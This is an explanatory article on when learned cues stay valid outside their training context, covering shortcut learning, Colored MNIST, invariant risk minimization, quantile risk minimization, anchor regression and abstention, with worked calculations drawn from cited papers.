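# When to trust learned heuristics outside their training context

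## What is a contextual cue, and when is it off-distribution?

A contextual cue is a feature of a thing's surroundings that helps to identify the thing. Image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into categories, learn many such cues in training. In photographs, cows mostly appear on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier can tell them apart well by the color of the ground alone. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. The service labeled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach described water, shore and the absence of people, and none named an animal.

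Suppose a classifier relies on grass to tell cows from camels, and someone uses it unchanged in three new places. On dairy farms in another country, cows still stand on grass, so the cue still works. In a safari park that keeps cows and camels on the same lawn, every photograph shows grass, so the grass doesn't help identify the animal. Where camels graze on irrigated fields and cattle rest on the beach, the cue points to the wrong animal nearly every time.

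The *label* is the right answer for an example, here "cow" or "camel". A *cue* is any feature of the input or situation that a system uses to predict the label or choose an action. A *heuristic* is a simple rule based on one or a few cues that ignores other information, such as "if the ground is green, answer cow". An *environment* is a setting that produces data with its own fixed statistics, such as a single farm, hospital or camera site. A system is *off-distribution* when it operates in an environment whose statistics differ from those of its training data.

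*Cue validity* is how often a cue points to the right label in an environment. Psychologists use the term in much the same sense for the cues that people rely on. With two equally common labels, a cue with a validity of 50% is no better than chance, and one with a lower validity points to the wrong label more often than the right one. The pasture cue might have a validity of 95% on the dairy farms, 50% in the safari park and 5% among the irrigated fields.

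A cue is *stable* if the probability of the label given the cue is the same in every environment under consideration, and *unstable* otherwise. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines the terms this way. Stability therefore depends on which environments are included. Pasture may be stable across dairy farms but unstable once the safari park is added. A cue can also keep working off-distribution, as pasture does on the foreign farms despite their different breeds, fences and light.

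Beery and colleagues also measured how a change of place affects accuracy, using camera traps, the fixed cameras that biologists leave in the wild to photograph passing animals. They trained a classifier at ten sites in the American Southwest and tested it on the same kinds of animals. It got 19% of images wrong at the training sites and 41% at new ones. When they cropped each image to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. The rate was still more than twice as high at the new sites, so scenery is probably only part of the problem, though a box around an animal still contains some ground.

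Much larger models trained on much broader data still rely on context. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that railway tracks push CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text, toward "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the object in the picture is unrelated to trains. In *ORIC* (2025), Li, Ling and colleagues took 50 yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs and, keeping the same photographs, changed the questions to ask about objects whose presence or absence was unexpected. Some were present but out of place, like a large vehicle at a baseball field, and others were plausible but absent, like a sheep in a field that held only a cow. GPT-5's F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 100 to 61. Fifty questions is a small sample, and some of the new objects may have been harder to see. GPT-5 scored 79 on the group's larger set of 2,000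 such questions.

When an object is small or blurred, the scene is often the best evidence of what it is, so relying on context can be reasonable. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that people also react faster to objects in expected surroundings, although missing context impairs recognition much less in people than in neural networks.

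### Which changes break a cue

Researchers usually classify changes between environments by which part of the data's statistics differs. Here, x is the input, y is the label, and P(y | x) is the probability of the label given the input. The definitions and examples follow the chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays fixed. A classifier learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to label cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat.
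- **Label shift:** the frequency of the labels P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays fixed. An illness becomes rarer but causes the same symptoms as before.
- **Concept shift:** P(y | x) itself changes. The same soft drink goes by different names in different parts of the United States.

Concept shift can invalidate a cue outright, because the same evidence now goes with a different answer. Label shift is milder. Suppose 90% of people with an illness have a fever, and 10% of people without it do. In a clinic where half the patients have the illness, 90% of the feverish ones have it. In a clinic where 5% of patients have it, only 32% of the feverish ones do. Fever is a much less valid cue in the second clinic, but it is still evidence of illness because it is nine times as common among the ill. A system can correct for the change if it has the new base rate.

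Covariate shift is the confusing case, because the answer depends on whether x means the whole input or just the cue. A cow on a beach is still a cow. For whole photographs, then, moving from pastures to beaches is a covariate shift, and a rule that used everything in the picture correctly would survive it. But for a heuristic that uses only the ground, the same move is a concept shift: the probability of "cow" given sand has gone up. Formally, if c is the cue and r is the rest of the input, then

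P(y | c) = Σ P(y | c, r) · P(r | c), summing over r.

A change in what tends to accompany the cue, P(r | c), can change the cue's validity even if every combination of c and r keeps its label. A heuristic saves effort by ignoring information, but this also exposes it to these shifts.

Covariate shift can also stop a system from detecting a cue that is still valid. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night.

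Dive into Deep Learning describes a case in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight while the pictures stay the same. A system that sees only the pictures could not detect the change, so every method for handling distribution shift has to assume something about how environments may differ.

### What "spurious" means

Many papers would call the pasture cue "spurious", but the word has several meanings. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, meaning that two things go together by coincidence or because a third thing drives both. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) uses the word for a correlation that we don't expect to hold in the future as it did in the past. Other researchers use it for any feature that the developer didn't want the model to use. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, opens with the statistical sense, but then formally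 defines the term using attributes that are "non-predictive" of the class, without mentioning causes.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, sorted 287 machine-learning papers by their objections to spurious correlations. In 126 papers the objection was that the correlation fails to generalize, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it does harm, and in 53 that a person wouldn't use it. Only 12 based an objection on causation. A paper could count under more than one objection.

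A cue can be non-causal and still be stable. A fever doesn't cause an infection, and bringing the fever down doesn't cure the infection, but doctors are right to diagnose from symptoms. The cue is stable as long as the illness is about equally common from place to place and produces the same symptoms. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides. Neither causes the other, since both follow the phase of the moon, but a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well.

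A cue can also be stable and still be objectionable. Because so much online abuse targets minority groups, the mention of such a group predicts that a post is toxic, and Bell and Wang treat this relationship as stable. A filter that uses the cue will still flag innocent posts by and about those groups. The objection here is about who is harmed by the errors, and measuring the cue's validity can't settle it. Stability is what matters for deciding whether a cue will work in a new setting, and "unstable" is the clearer word for cues that lack it.

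### Shortcut learning

Research on cues that are spurious in the "unintended" sense goes by the name *shortcut learning*. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In their smallest example, a network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers changed the positions, so it had learned to classify by position.

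A standard test could not have revealed this, because developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random part of their data, and all three rules give the same answers on such a set. Only data in which shape, size and position point to different answers can distinguish the rules. The training images also don't show that the intended rule was about shape. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

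In one real case, a pneumonia classifier scored well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The model had learned to recognize the hospital very well, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scans. Since some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others, knowing the hospital allowed a fairly good prediction with little information about the lungs. The cue was valid at the hospitals in the training data but not at hospitals the model had never seen.

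Animals do the same. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle colors but were actually smelling the paint. In trained agents, which choose actions instead of labels, the counterpart is *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent off-distribution competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

### Colored MNIST

Researchers often study unstable cues with an artificial dataset in which they know exactly how valid each cue is. Arjovsky and colleagues built one such dataset, Colored MNIST, from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used it to test invariant risk minimization, a training method that compares environments to find stable cues.

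1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, so the shape of the digit indicates the right answer 75% of the time in every environment.
3. Color the digit red or green to match the final label, but with a fixed rate of mismatches. Color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

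Shape is a stable cue with moderate validity. Color is an unstable cue that predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, but its correlation with the label reverses in the test.

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), pools the training data and minimizes the average error. With equal amounts of data from the two training environments, color has a pooled validity of 85%. Shape and color disagree on about a third of the images, and when they do, color is right 65% of the time. A model trained to minimize errors should therefore rely on color, and adding shape as a tiebreaker changes none of its answers. In the test environment, the two cues disagree on 70% of images, and color is right in less than 4% of those cases.

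Arjovsky and colleagues' ERM model classified 87.4% of its training images correctly, but only 17.1% of its test images. No rule based on shape and color alone could be expected to beat 85% in training, so the network probably memorized some individual images as well. Its test score is also a little above the 10% it would get by using color alone, which suggests that shape had some influence. The same kind of network trained on gray images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in testing.

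ERM worked as intended when it preferred color, because color was the better cue in the data. Pooling the two environments removed the only sign that color was unstable, the difference between 80% and 90%. Real data often strengthens the preference for unstable cues, because they tend to be easier to detect than stable ones; for example, a large patch of green is a simpler pattern than the outline of a cow.

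### Keeping, dropping or checking a cue

A developer who learns that a cue is unstable can keep it, drop it, or have the system check whether it holds in the current environment. Much of the research on spurious correlations aims to drop such cues. For example, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to remove learned associations between objects and backgrounds from trained models. *Blanket suppression* means training a system to ignore a cue everywhere because it fails somewhere. *Calibrated reliance* means weighting the cue by how likely it is to hold in the current environment.

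Training a model to ignore misleading cues can reduce its overall performance. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading cue in photographs, such as an umbrella that leads a model to answer "rainy" on a visibly sunny day. They then trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on synthetic images containing many such cues. Its accuracy on kinds of cue it had not seen before rose from 35% to 78%, but its overall performance fell by 14%. Yang and colleagues infer that models' ordinary performance depends partly on these shortcuts. That seems right, but the benchmark can't show whether the trade was worth making, because it contains only pictures in which the cue misleads. In everyday photographs, an umbrella is usually a good sign of rain.

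We can quantify the choice with Colored MNIST. The table shows the best accuracy each policy could reach at different validities of color, calculated from how the dataset is built.

| Validity of color | Always follow color | Ignore color, use shape | Weight color by its known validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | 90% |

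In the bottom row, color is wrong nine times in ten, which makes it as informative as a color that is right nine times in ten, provided the system reverses it. Always suppressing color avoids the risk but also discards that information. The last column, however, assumes that the system is given the validity of color. A deployed system has to estimate it, usually without labels from the new environment, and if it estimates 90% when the true value is 10%, its accuracy falls back to 10%.

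## How much should a cue count when its validity is uncertain?

A system in a new environment has to decide how much to trust its cues before it knows how valid they are. We can calculate the best decision for a simplified version of Colored MNIST with two possible environments. A digit's shape indicates the right label 75% of the time in both. Its color indicates the right label 90% of the time in the normal environment and 10% in the reversed one. The system assigns probability q to being in the normal environment. The two labels are equally common, and shape and color are independent given the label, so knowing that shape indicates the wrong label doesn't help predict whether color does.

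### When to follow, ignore or reverse a cue

For a single image, the probability that color is right is

p = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

When the two cues disagree, the system should follow the one that is more likely to be right. It should follow color if p is above 0.75, which happens when q is above 0.8125. If p is below 0.25, which happens when q is below 0.1875, the opposite of what color suggests is right more than 75% of the time, so the system should choose that opposite. When q is between 0.1875 and 0.8125, it should ignore color and answer by shape.

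The system should therefore sometimes ignore a cue that probably works. At q = 0.8, there is an 80% chance that color is the better cue, but following it gives an expected accuracy of 74%, against 75% for shape. Compared with shape, color gains 15 percentage points in the normal environment and loses 65 in the reversed one, so color is more accurate on average only if the normal environment is more than 65/15, or about 4.3, times as likely as the reversed one.

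The break-even point also depends on how reliable the alternative is. If shape were right only 60% of the time, color would be worth following once q reached 0.625. With no stable cue, q = 0.5 would be enough.

### What it is worth to find out

A system that can identify its environment scores 90% in either one, because it can reverse the color cue when necessary. Identifying the environment therefore raises accuracy to 90% from the best achievable without that information.

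| q | Best policy without knowing | Expected accuracy | Gain from finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Follow color | 89.2% | 0.8 points |
| 0.95 | Follow color | 86% | 4 points |
| 0.90 | Follow color | 82% | 8 points |
| 0.80 | Ignore color | 75% | 15 points |
| 0.50 | Ignore color | 75% | 15 points |
| 0.10 | Reverse color | 82% | 8 points |

The gain stays at 15 points between the two break-even values. Weak evidence in this range may be worth nothing. For example, a hint that raises q from 0.5 to 0.7 leaves the best policy and its accuracy unchanged.

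A few correct labels can be enough to check whether a cue is valid. The majority of five labeled images from the new environment will correctly show whether color is normal or reversed 99% of the time. If labeling an image counts as much as one error, the five labels are worth collecting when the system will classify more than about 60 images at q = 0.9, or about 600 at q = 0.99. Whether to check a cue thus depends on how long the system will stay in the environment as well as on how doubtful the cue is.

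### Average and worst-case risk

The accuracies in the table are averages over environments, but a system's errors tend to cluster within environments. A system that follows color at q = 0.9 has a 0.9 probability of scoring 90% in a given environment and otherwise scores 10%. Its expected accuracy is 82%, but some people would prefer a guaranteed 75% to avoid the risk of scoring 10%.

Let R_e(f) be the *risk* of a predictor f in environment e, meaning its average loss there. In this example the risk is the error rate. Minimizing average risk,

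min over f of E_e[R_e(f)],

gives the break-even points above. The drawback is that a good average can hide complete failures. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that a rule with an average error of 25% might be perfect in three quarters of environments and wrong about everything in the rest.

Minimizing worst-case risk,

min over f of max_e R_e(f),

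means ignoring color even at q = 0.999, because an error rate of 90% in the reversed environment is worse than 25%. Blanket suppression is therefore the right policy for someone who cares only about the worst environment.

Which cue a worst-case objective chooses depends on the environments it considers. In the two training environments of the original Colored MNIST, color has an error rate of at most 20%, compared with 25% for shape, so an objective that considers only those environments will choose color. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) tested one such method, group DRO, which minimizes the largest loss among the training groups. Its accuracy was 29% in the test environment, where the relationship between color and label is reversed, hardly better than the 28% from ordinary training.

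There are objectives between the two extremes. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, use one from finance called *conditional value at risk*, which averages the risk over the worst 1 − λ of environments. At λ = 0 it is the average risk, and at λ = 1 the worst-case risk. In the two-environment example, color is worth following if

q > 1 − 0.1875(1 − λ).

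The threshold rises from 0.8125 at λ = 0 to 0.906 at λ = 0.5 and 0.981 at λ = 0.9.

### Quantile risk minimization

Eastwood and colleagues argue that worst-case training is too conservative and average training too fragile, and that a predictor should instead perform well with a chosen probability α. Their *quantile risk minimization* looks for the predictor f with the smallest t such that

Pr_e(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α.

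If α is 0.95, then t is an error rate that the predictor will stay within in 95% of environments. Following color keeps the error rate to 10% with probability q. If q is at least α, this satisfies the condition and beats the 25% of shape. If q is smaller, the condition only holds at t = 90%, and the method ignores color. (When α is low enough, the same reasoning can favor reversing it.)

The parameter α is easy to interpret, but the quantile objective doesn't account for how bad the remaining environments are. With α = 0.5 and q = 0.6, optimizing it would mean following color for an expected accuracy of 58%, even though ignoring color would give 75%. Conditional value at risk avoids this problem by averaging over the bad cases. When using quantiles, a high α is therefore the better choice if failures can be severe.

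In practice, the distribution of risks over all environments is unknown, so Eastwood and colleagues estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to a predictor's risks in the training environments. The curve's tail extends beyond the largest observed risk, so the method can account for environments worse than any in training. In a rough calculation for Colored MNIST, color has training error rates of 10% and 20%, with a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of about 7%. Shape has an error rate of 25% in both environments. If we fit a normal distribution to each pair, the α-quantile for color exceeds 25% once α is above about 0.92, and the method switches to shape.

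In the experiment, this approach scored 71.4% in the reversed test environment, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on gray digits, although it needed a phase of ordinary training first. It reached that score by extrapolating from a difference of ten points between two environments. The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, because two risks are too few to determine it.

A dataset with many environments is a better test. On iWildCam, which has camera-trap photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras, training with α = 0.9 lowered the 90th percentile of the loss across test cameras from 2.73 to 1.81. The average loss also fell, from 1.31 to 0.98, although the objective doesn't guarantee this. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may not be representative. On a dataset of molecules with over 43,000 test environments, ordinary training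 had the lowest average loss by a small margin, but its worst loss was 16.0, compared with 7.2 for α = 0.99.

### Anchor regression

So far the system has either followed a cue fully or ignored it. When the task is to predict a number, it can also give the cue partial weight. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method that sets this weight according to how far the new environment might shift from the training data.

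The method needs an *anchor*, a variable from outside the system that accounts for differences in the data, such as which hospital a record came from. Let r = y − x·b be the prediction error with weights b, and let r_A be the part of that error that a linear function of the anchor can predict. If the anchor is a list of hospitals, r_A is the average error at each hospital. Anchor regression chooses b to minimize

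E[(r − r_A)²] + γ · E[r_A²].

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line. A larger γ adds a penalty to errors that differ systematically between environments. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the formula equals the largest expected squared error over a set of bounded shifts in the same directions as the differences in the training data. γ limits the squared size of these shifts. With γ = 4, for example, the method minimizes the worst-case error over shifts up to twice as large as those in training.

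Their example has one cue x, an outcome y and a hidden factor h that raises both:

x = a + h + noise, y = x + 2h + noise.

The anchor a is −1 or +1, and h and the noise terms have variance 1. Raising x by one unit raises y by one unit. But x also tends to be high when h is high, so least squares gives x a weight of 1.67. The extra 0.67 improves predictions as long as x varies mostly for the usual reasons, and makes them worse when something else shifts x. The table gives the expected squared error for three settings, calculated from these equations.

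| γ | Weight on x | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2.24 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The weight of 1.00 keeps only the causal effect. It is safe against any shift in x, but it is the best of the three only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that if the environment shifts h instead, the causal weight can do worse than least squares at every size of shift.

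γ is also linked to the quantiles of the previous method. If all the variables are normally distributed, anchor regression with γ = 3.84 minimizes the 95% quantile of the expected squared error across values of the anchor, and least squares minimizes about the 68% quantile.

Anchor regression would not help with the reversed colors. It penalizes differences in average error between environments, and when labels and colors are balanced, a linear rule based on color has an average error of zero in both. The relation between color and label can therefore flip without changing the penalty. Anchor regression can also fail when there are several cues but few environments. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) shows that two environments impose only one restriction, that their average errors be equal, so even an unlimited γ may not recover the causal weights.

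*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger et al., 2025) applied the method to 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. A γ above 1 could reduce the squared error in predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, by around 1% for several databases and 3% for a Chinese children's hospital, the one most unlike the training data. These gains are more useful than they look, because for some databases a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match them.

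But choosing γ was hard. The researchers left out one training database at a time and picked the γ that worked best on it. This usually gave values between 1 and 4, which were reasonable for hospitals like those in training but too small for the most dissimilar ones. The right γ depends on how much the new hospital differs from the training hospitals, but the training databases only show how much they differ from each other.

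### Abstaining

A system can also abstain when its answer is uncertain and pass the case to a person. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and c for abstaining. If the most likely label has probability m, answering has an expected loss of 1 − m. *Chow's rule*, from 1970, is therefore to answer if m is above 1 − c and abstain if it is below. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers only if m is above 0.8. The rule extends to errors with unequal penalties. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the system abstains when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the penalty for abstaining.

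Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are right. Suppose a system with c = 0.2 assumes that color is still right 90% of the time. When shape and color agree, its confidence is 96%, so it answers. When they disagree, its confidence in color is 75%, so it abstains.

| | Normal environment | Reversed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Images where the cues agree | 70% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the shared answer | 96% | 25% |
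| Accuracy of shape where the cues disagree | 25% | 96% |

In the normal environment the policy works well, averaging a loss of 0.085 per image, compared with 0.10 for always following color. In the reversed environment, the system answers only the images it usually gets wrong, with a stated confidence of 96%, and abstains on those where shape alone would nearly always be right. Its average loss there is 0.365, compared with 0.25 for answering every image by shape and 0.20 for always abstaining.

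The system's confidence should account for the uncertainty about color. At q = 0.5, color carries no information about a single image, so confidence is 75% on every image and the system should always abstain. Once q exceeds about 0.59, it should answer on images where the cues agree.

Scaling down the old confidence is not enough. It preserves the order of the predictions, but in the reversed environment, images where the cues disagree deserve more confidence than images where they agree. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) finds more generally that such rescaling does little to improve abstention, because it rarely changes which predictions rank highest. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that some other methods measure how far an input lies from the training data. These methods would also miss the reversal, since every combination of digit and color occurs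 in training.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found the same kind of failure in trained models. They divided each of five datasets with known unstable cues into groups by label and cue. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. But on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is an unstable cue for hair color, accuracy in the worst group fell. The more confident the model was about an image from that group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On a dataset of sentence pairs, abstaining on half of the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group.

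Abstention helped every group after Jones and colleagues used group DRO to train models that were about equally accurate across groups. Group DRO requires group labels in training, and the groups have to include cases where the cue fails, so a developer who has never seen the cue fail can't use this remedy.

### Where the probability could come from

The simplest estimate of q is the share of past environments that were normal, but a few normal environments are weak evidence that q is high. If q were 0.7, two training environments would both be normal 49% of the time. It takes 15 normal environments in a row to be 95% confident that q is above 0.8125, and 59 to be equally confident that it is above 0.95. Several of the standard image datasets that Eastwood and colleagues tested have only four or six environments.

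A Bayesian can estimate q from less data, but the estimate then depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If every value of q is equally likely beforehand, two normal environments give an estimate of 0.75, so the system should ignore color. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. It gives 0.83 from the same two environments, so the system should follow color.

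A system can need many more training environments when it has to learn which cues matter as well as how far to trust them. Dwork and colleagues assume only that some rule works acceptably in every environment and that the training environments are a random sample. They prove that the number needed to do well in nearly all new environments is, up to logarithmic factors, at most proportional to the flexibility of the set of rules. They measure flexibility by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. For a large neural network, this bound far exceeds the number of environments that anyone collects, though the true requirement can be much smaller if the environments are similar.

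All these estimates assume that the new environment comes from the same population as the old ones. Eastwood and colleagues say a developer could make this roughly true by choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data with the desired α, and deploying to all US hospitals. They concede that this process would be expensive and that new hospitals could undermine it. The process also gives no guarantee for a hospital in another country.

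Singh and colleagues object to the approach itself. They argue that uncertainty about where someone will use a model is different from uncertainty due to limited data, and that collecting more data doesn't reduce it. They cite the statistician Peter Walley's argument that assuming a probability distribution over environments amounts to assuming a single known environment. In the worked example, once we fix q, color becomes an ordinary cue with a validity of 0.1 + 0.8q, and it no longer matters for the average accuracy that there are two environments.

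Their alternative is to let the user choose the degree of caution, λ, which they give the model as an extra input. A doctor who knows the hospital, for example, can set it at deployment. In a test on bicycle rentals, they measured how far each model fell short of one trained for the user's actual λ. The largest shortfall was 0.42 for their model, 0.66 for one trained for the worst case and 4.81 for one trained for the average. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to guess the user's preference, but the user still needs some idea of how likely the cue is to fail.

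The objection about data is right if the additional data comes from the same environments, because a million more images from two normal environments wouldn't show how common reversed ones are. But data from the new environment can help. For the children's hospital in the intensive-care study, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched the best result Londschien and colleagues got from the external databases alone.

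## Can comparing training environments show which cues to drop?

A developer who doesn't know how often a cue will fail can look for signs of instability in the training data. In Colored MNIST, color predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. That difference is a sign that color is unstable, but ordinary training loses it by pooling the environments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues tested on that dataset, keeps the environments separate and looks for a predictor whose cues relate to the label in the same way in all of them.

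### How IRM works

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A *representation* Φ turns the input into features, and a *classifier* w turns those features into a prediction. The representation determines which cues are available to the classifier. IRM requires a single w to be the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment:

min over Φ, w of Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w minimizes R_e(·∘Φ) for every training environment e.

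R_e is the risk in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w.

Suppose Φ keeps only the color of a digit. The best classifier then gives the matching label a probability of 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. No single classifier is optimal in both, so Φ violates the constraint. If Φ keeps only shape, the best classifier gives the matching label a probability of 75% in both environments, so Φ satisfies the constraint. A Φ that discards everything also satisfies it, because the best classifier then gives each label 50% in both environments, but its risk is higher, so IRM selects shape.

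This only works if the classifier outputs probabilities. If it output only labels and the risk were the error rate, "follow color" would be the best rule in both environments and would pass. IRM therefore needs a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as squared error.

The constraint puts one minimization inside another, which is hard to solve for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore used an approximation called IRMv1. The network outputs a single number φ(x), the classifier multiplies it by a fixed w = 1, and training minimizes

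Σ_e [ R_e(φ) + λ · (the derivative of R_e(w·φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The derivative is zero when scaling all the outputs up or down would not reduce the risk in that environment. The weight λ controls how strongly training penalizes a nonzero derivative, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

If labels and cues are coded as +1 or −1 and the loss is ½(φ − y)², the best multiple of the color is 0.8 in the 90% environment and 0.6 in the 80% environment. A predictor that outputs 0.7 times the color uses too small a multiple in the first and too large a multiple in the second, so its derivatives are −0.07 and +0.07. A predictor that outputs 0.5 times the shape has a derivative of zero in both. The color predictor has the lower total risk, 0.51 against 0.75, so the shape predictor has the lower penalized risk only if λ is above about 24.

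On Colored MNIST, where color reverses in the test environment, Arjovsky and colleagues got these accuracies:

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRMv1 recovered most of what a network without color could achieve, but the network was selected partly on test data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues trained IRMv1 with many random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, while they chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues compared the methods over random settings, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss. But selecting a network by its performance in the training environments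 would have picked one that did worse in the test than always outputting zero, which favors neither label. IRMv1 can find the stable cue here, but a developer without test data might not know which run had found it.

### How many environments it takes

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyzed IRM with a simple model of how data arises:

1. Draw a label y, either +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment.
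2. Draw the stable features from a normal distribution with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², both the same everywhere.
3. Draw d_e unstable features from a normal distribution with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², which depend on the environment.
4. Combine all the features into an input x in a way that loses no information.

The learner knows which environment each example comes from and has unlimited data from each, so small samples can't explain any failure.

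Suppose the mixing in step 4 and the representation are both linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, IRM then drops every unstable feature if there are more than d_e training environments. If there are d_e or fewer and the means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses unstable features satisfies the constraint and has lower risk than the best stable predictor. IRM then relies on unstable features, because it minimizes risk among the predictors that satisfy the constraint.

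A combination of unstable features can look stable. Take two unstable features with variance 1, whose means are 2y and y in one environment and y and 2y in the other. Each feature is more informative in one environment than in the other, but their sum has mean 3y in both. The best classifier based on the sum is the same in both environments, so IRM doesn't exclude the sum. A third environment where both means are y would show that the sum is unstable, since its mean there is only 2y. Each environment adds one equation that a stable-looking combination has to satisfy, and ruling out every combination takes d_e + 1 equations, where d_e is the number of unstable features.

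We can add one stable feature with mean y and variance 1, and test in an environment where the unstable means are −2y and −y. With equally common labels, the model gives these accuracies:

| Features used | Both training environments | Reversed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of unstable features only | 98% | 2% |
| Both | 99% | 7% |

All three predictors satisfy IRM's constraint in training, and IRM selects the last. The second row illustrates another of their theorems, that a predictor using only unstable features can satisfy the constraint and still make fewer training errors than the best stable predictor. In their numerical examples, such predictors often existed until the number of environments came fairly close to the number of unstable features.

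This is a serious problem for photographs, because their backgrounds can vary in hundreds of ways and standard datasets have only a handful of environments. But other ways of comparing environments may need fewer. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in a variant of the same model, ordinary training and IRM both need a number of environments proportional to the number of unstable features. Its algorithm, which repeatedly matches the distributions of features across environments, needs a number proportional only to the logarithm of the number of unstable features. For a thousand unstable features, that means about ten environments instead of about a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

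### A predictor that looks invariant only in training

Neural networks learn nonlinear representations, and for these Rosenfeld and colleagues have a more pessimistic result. They construct a predictor that behaves in two ways:

- Near the training data, it uses only the stable features.
- Everywhere else, it uses all the features, with the weights that ordinary training would give them.

The construction relies on the fact that when the number of unstable features, d_e, is large and each has variance 1, nearly all examples lie about √d_e from the mean of their class and environment. Balls with a slightly larger radius around these means therefore contain almost all the training data. With 500 unstable features and a radius 22% larger than √500, the paper's formula implies that at most about one training example in 3 million falls outside the balls.

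IRMv1's penalty on this predictor shrinks with the square of that fraction, so it is practically zero. The predictor also has a lower risk than the truly invariant one on the few examples outside the balls, because it uses more information there. It can therefore score better on the training objective, and a developer would need millions of examples to distinguish the two.

A new environment can expose the problem without being very different. If its mean is moderately farther from every training mean than the radius of the balls, nearly all its examples fall outside them, and the predictor acts like one from ordinary training. If the unstable features also reverse strongly enough, the predictor's error rate exceeds about 97.5%. More environments would help only if their balls covered the range of possible new environments, and Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ordinary training should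 do just as well in that case.

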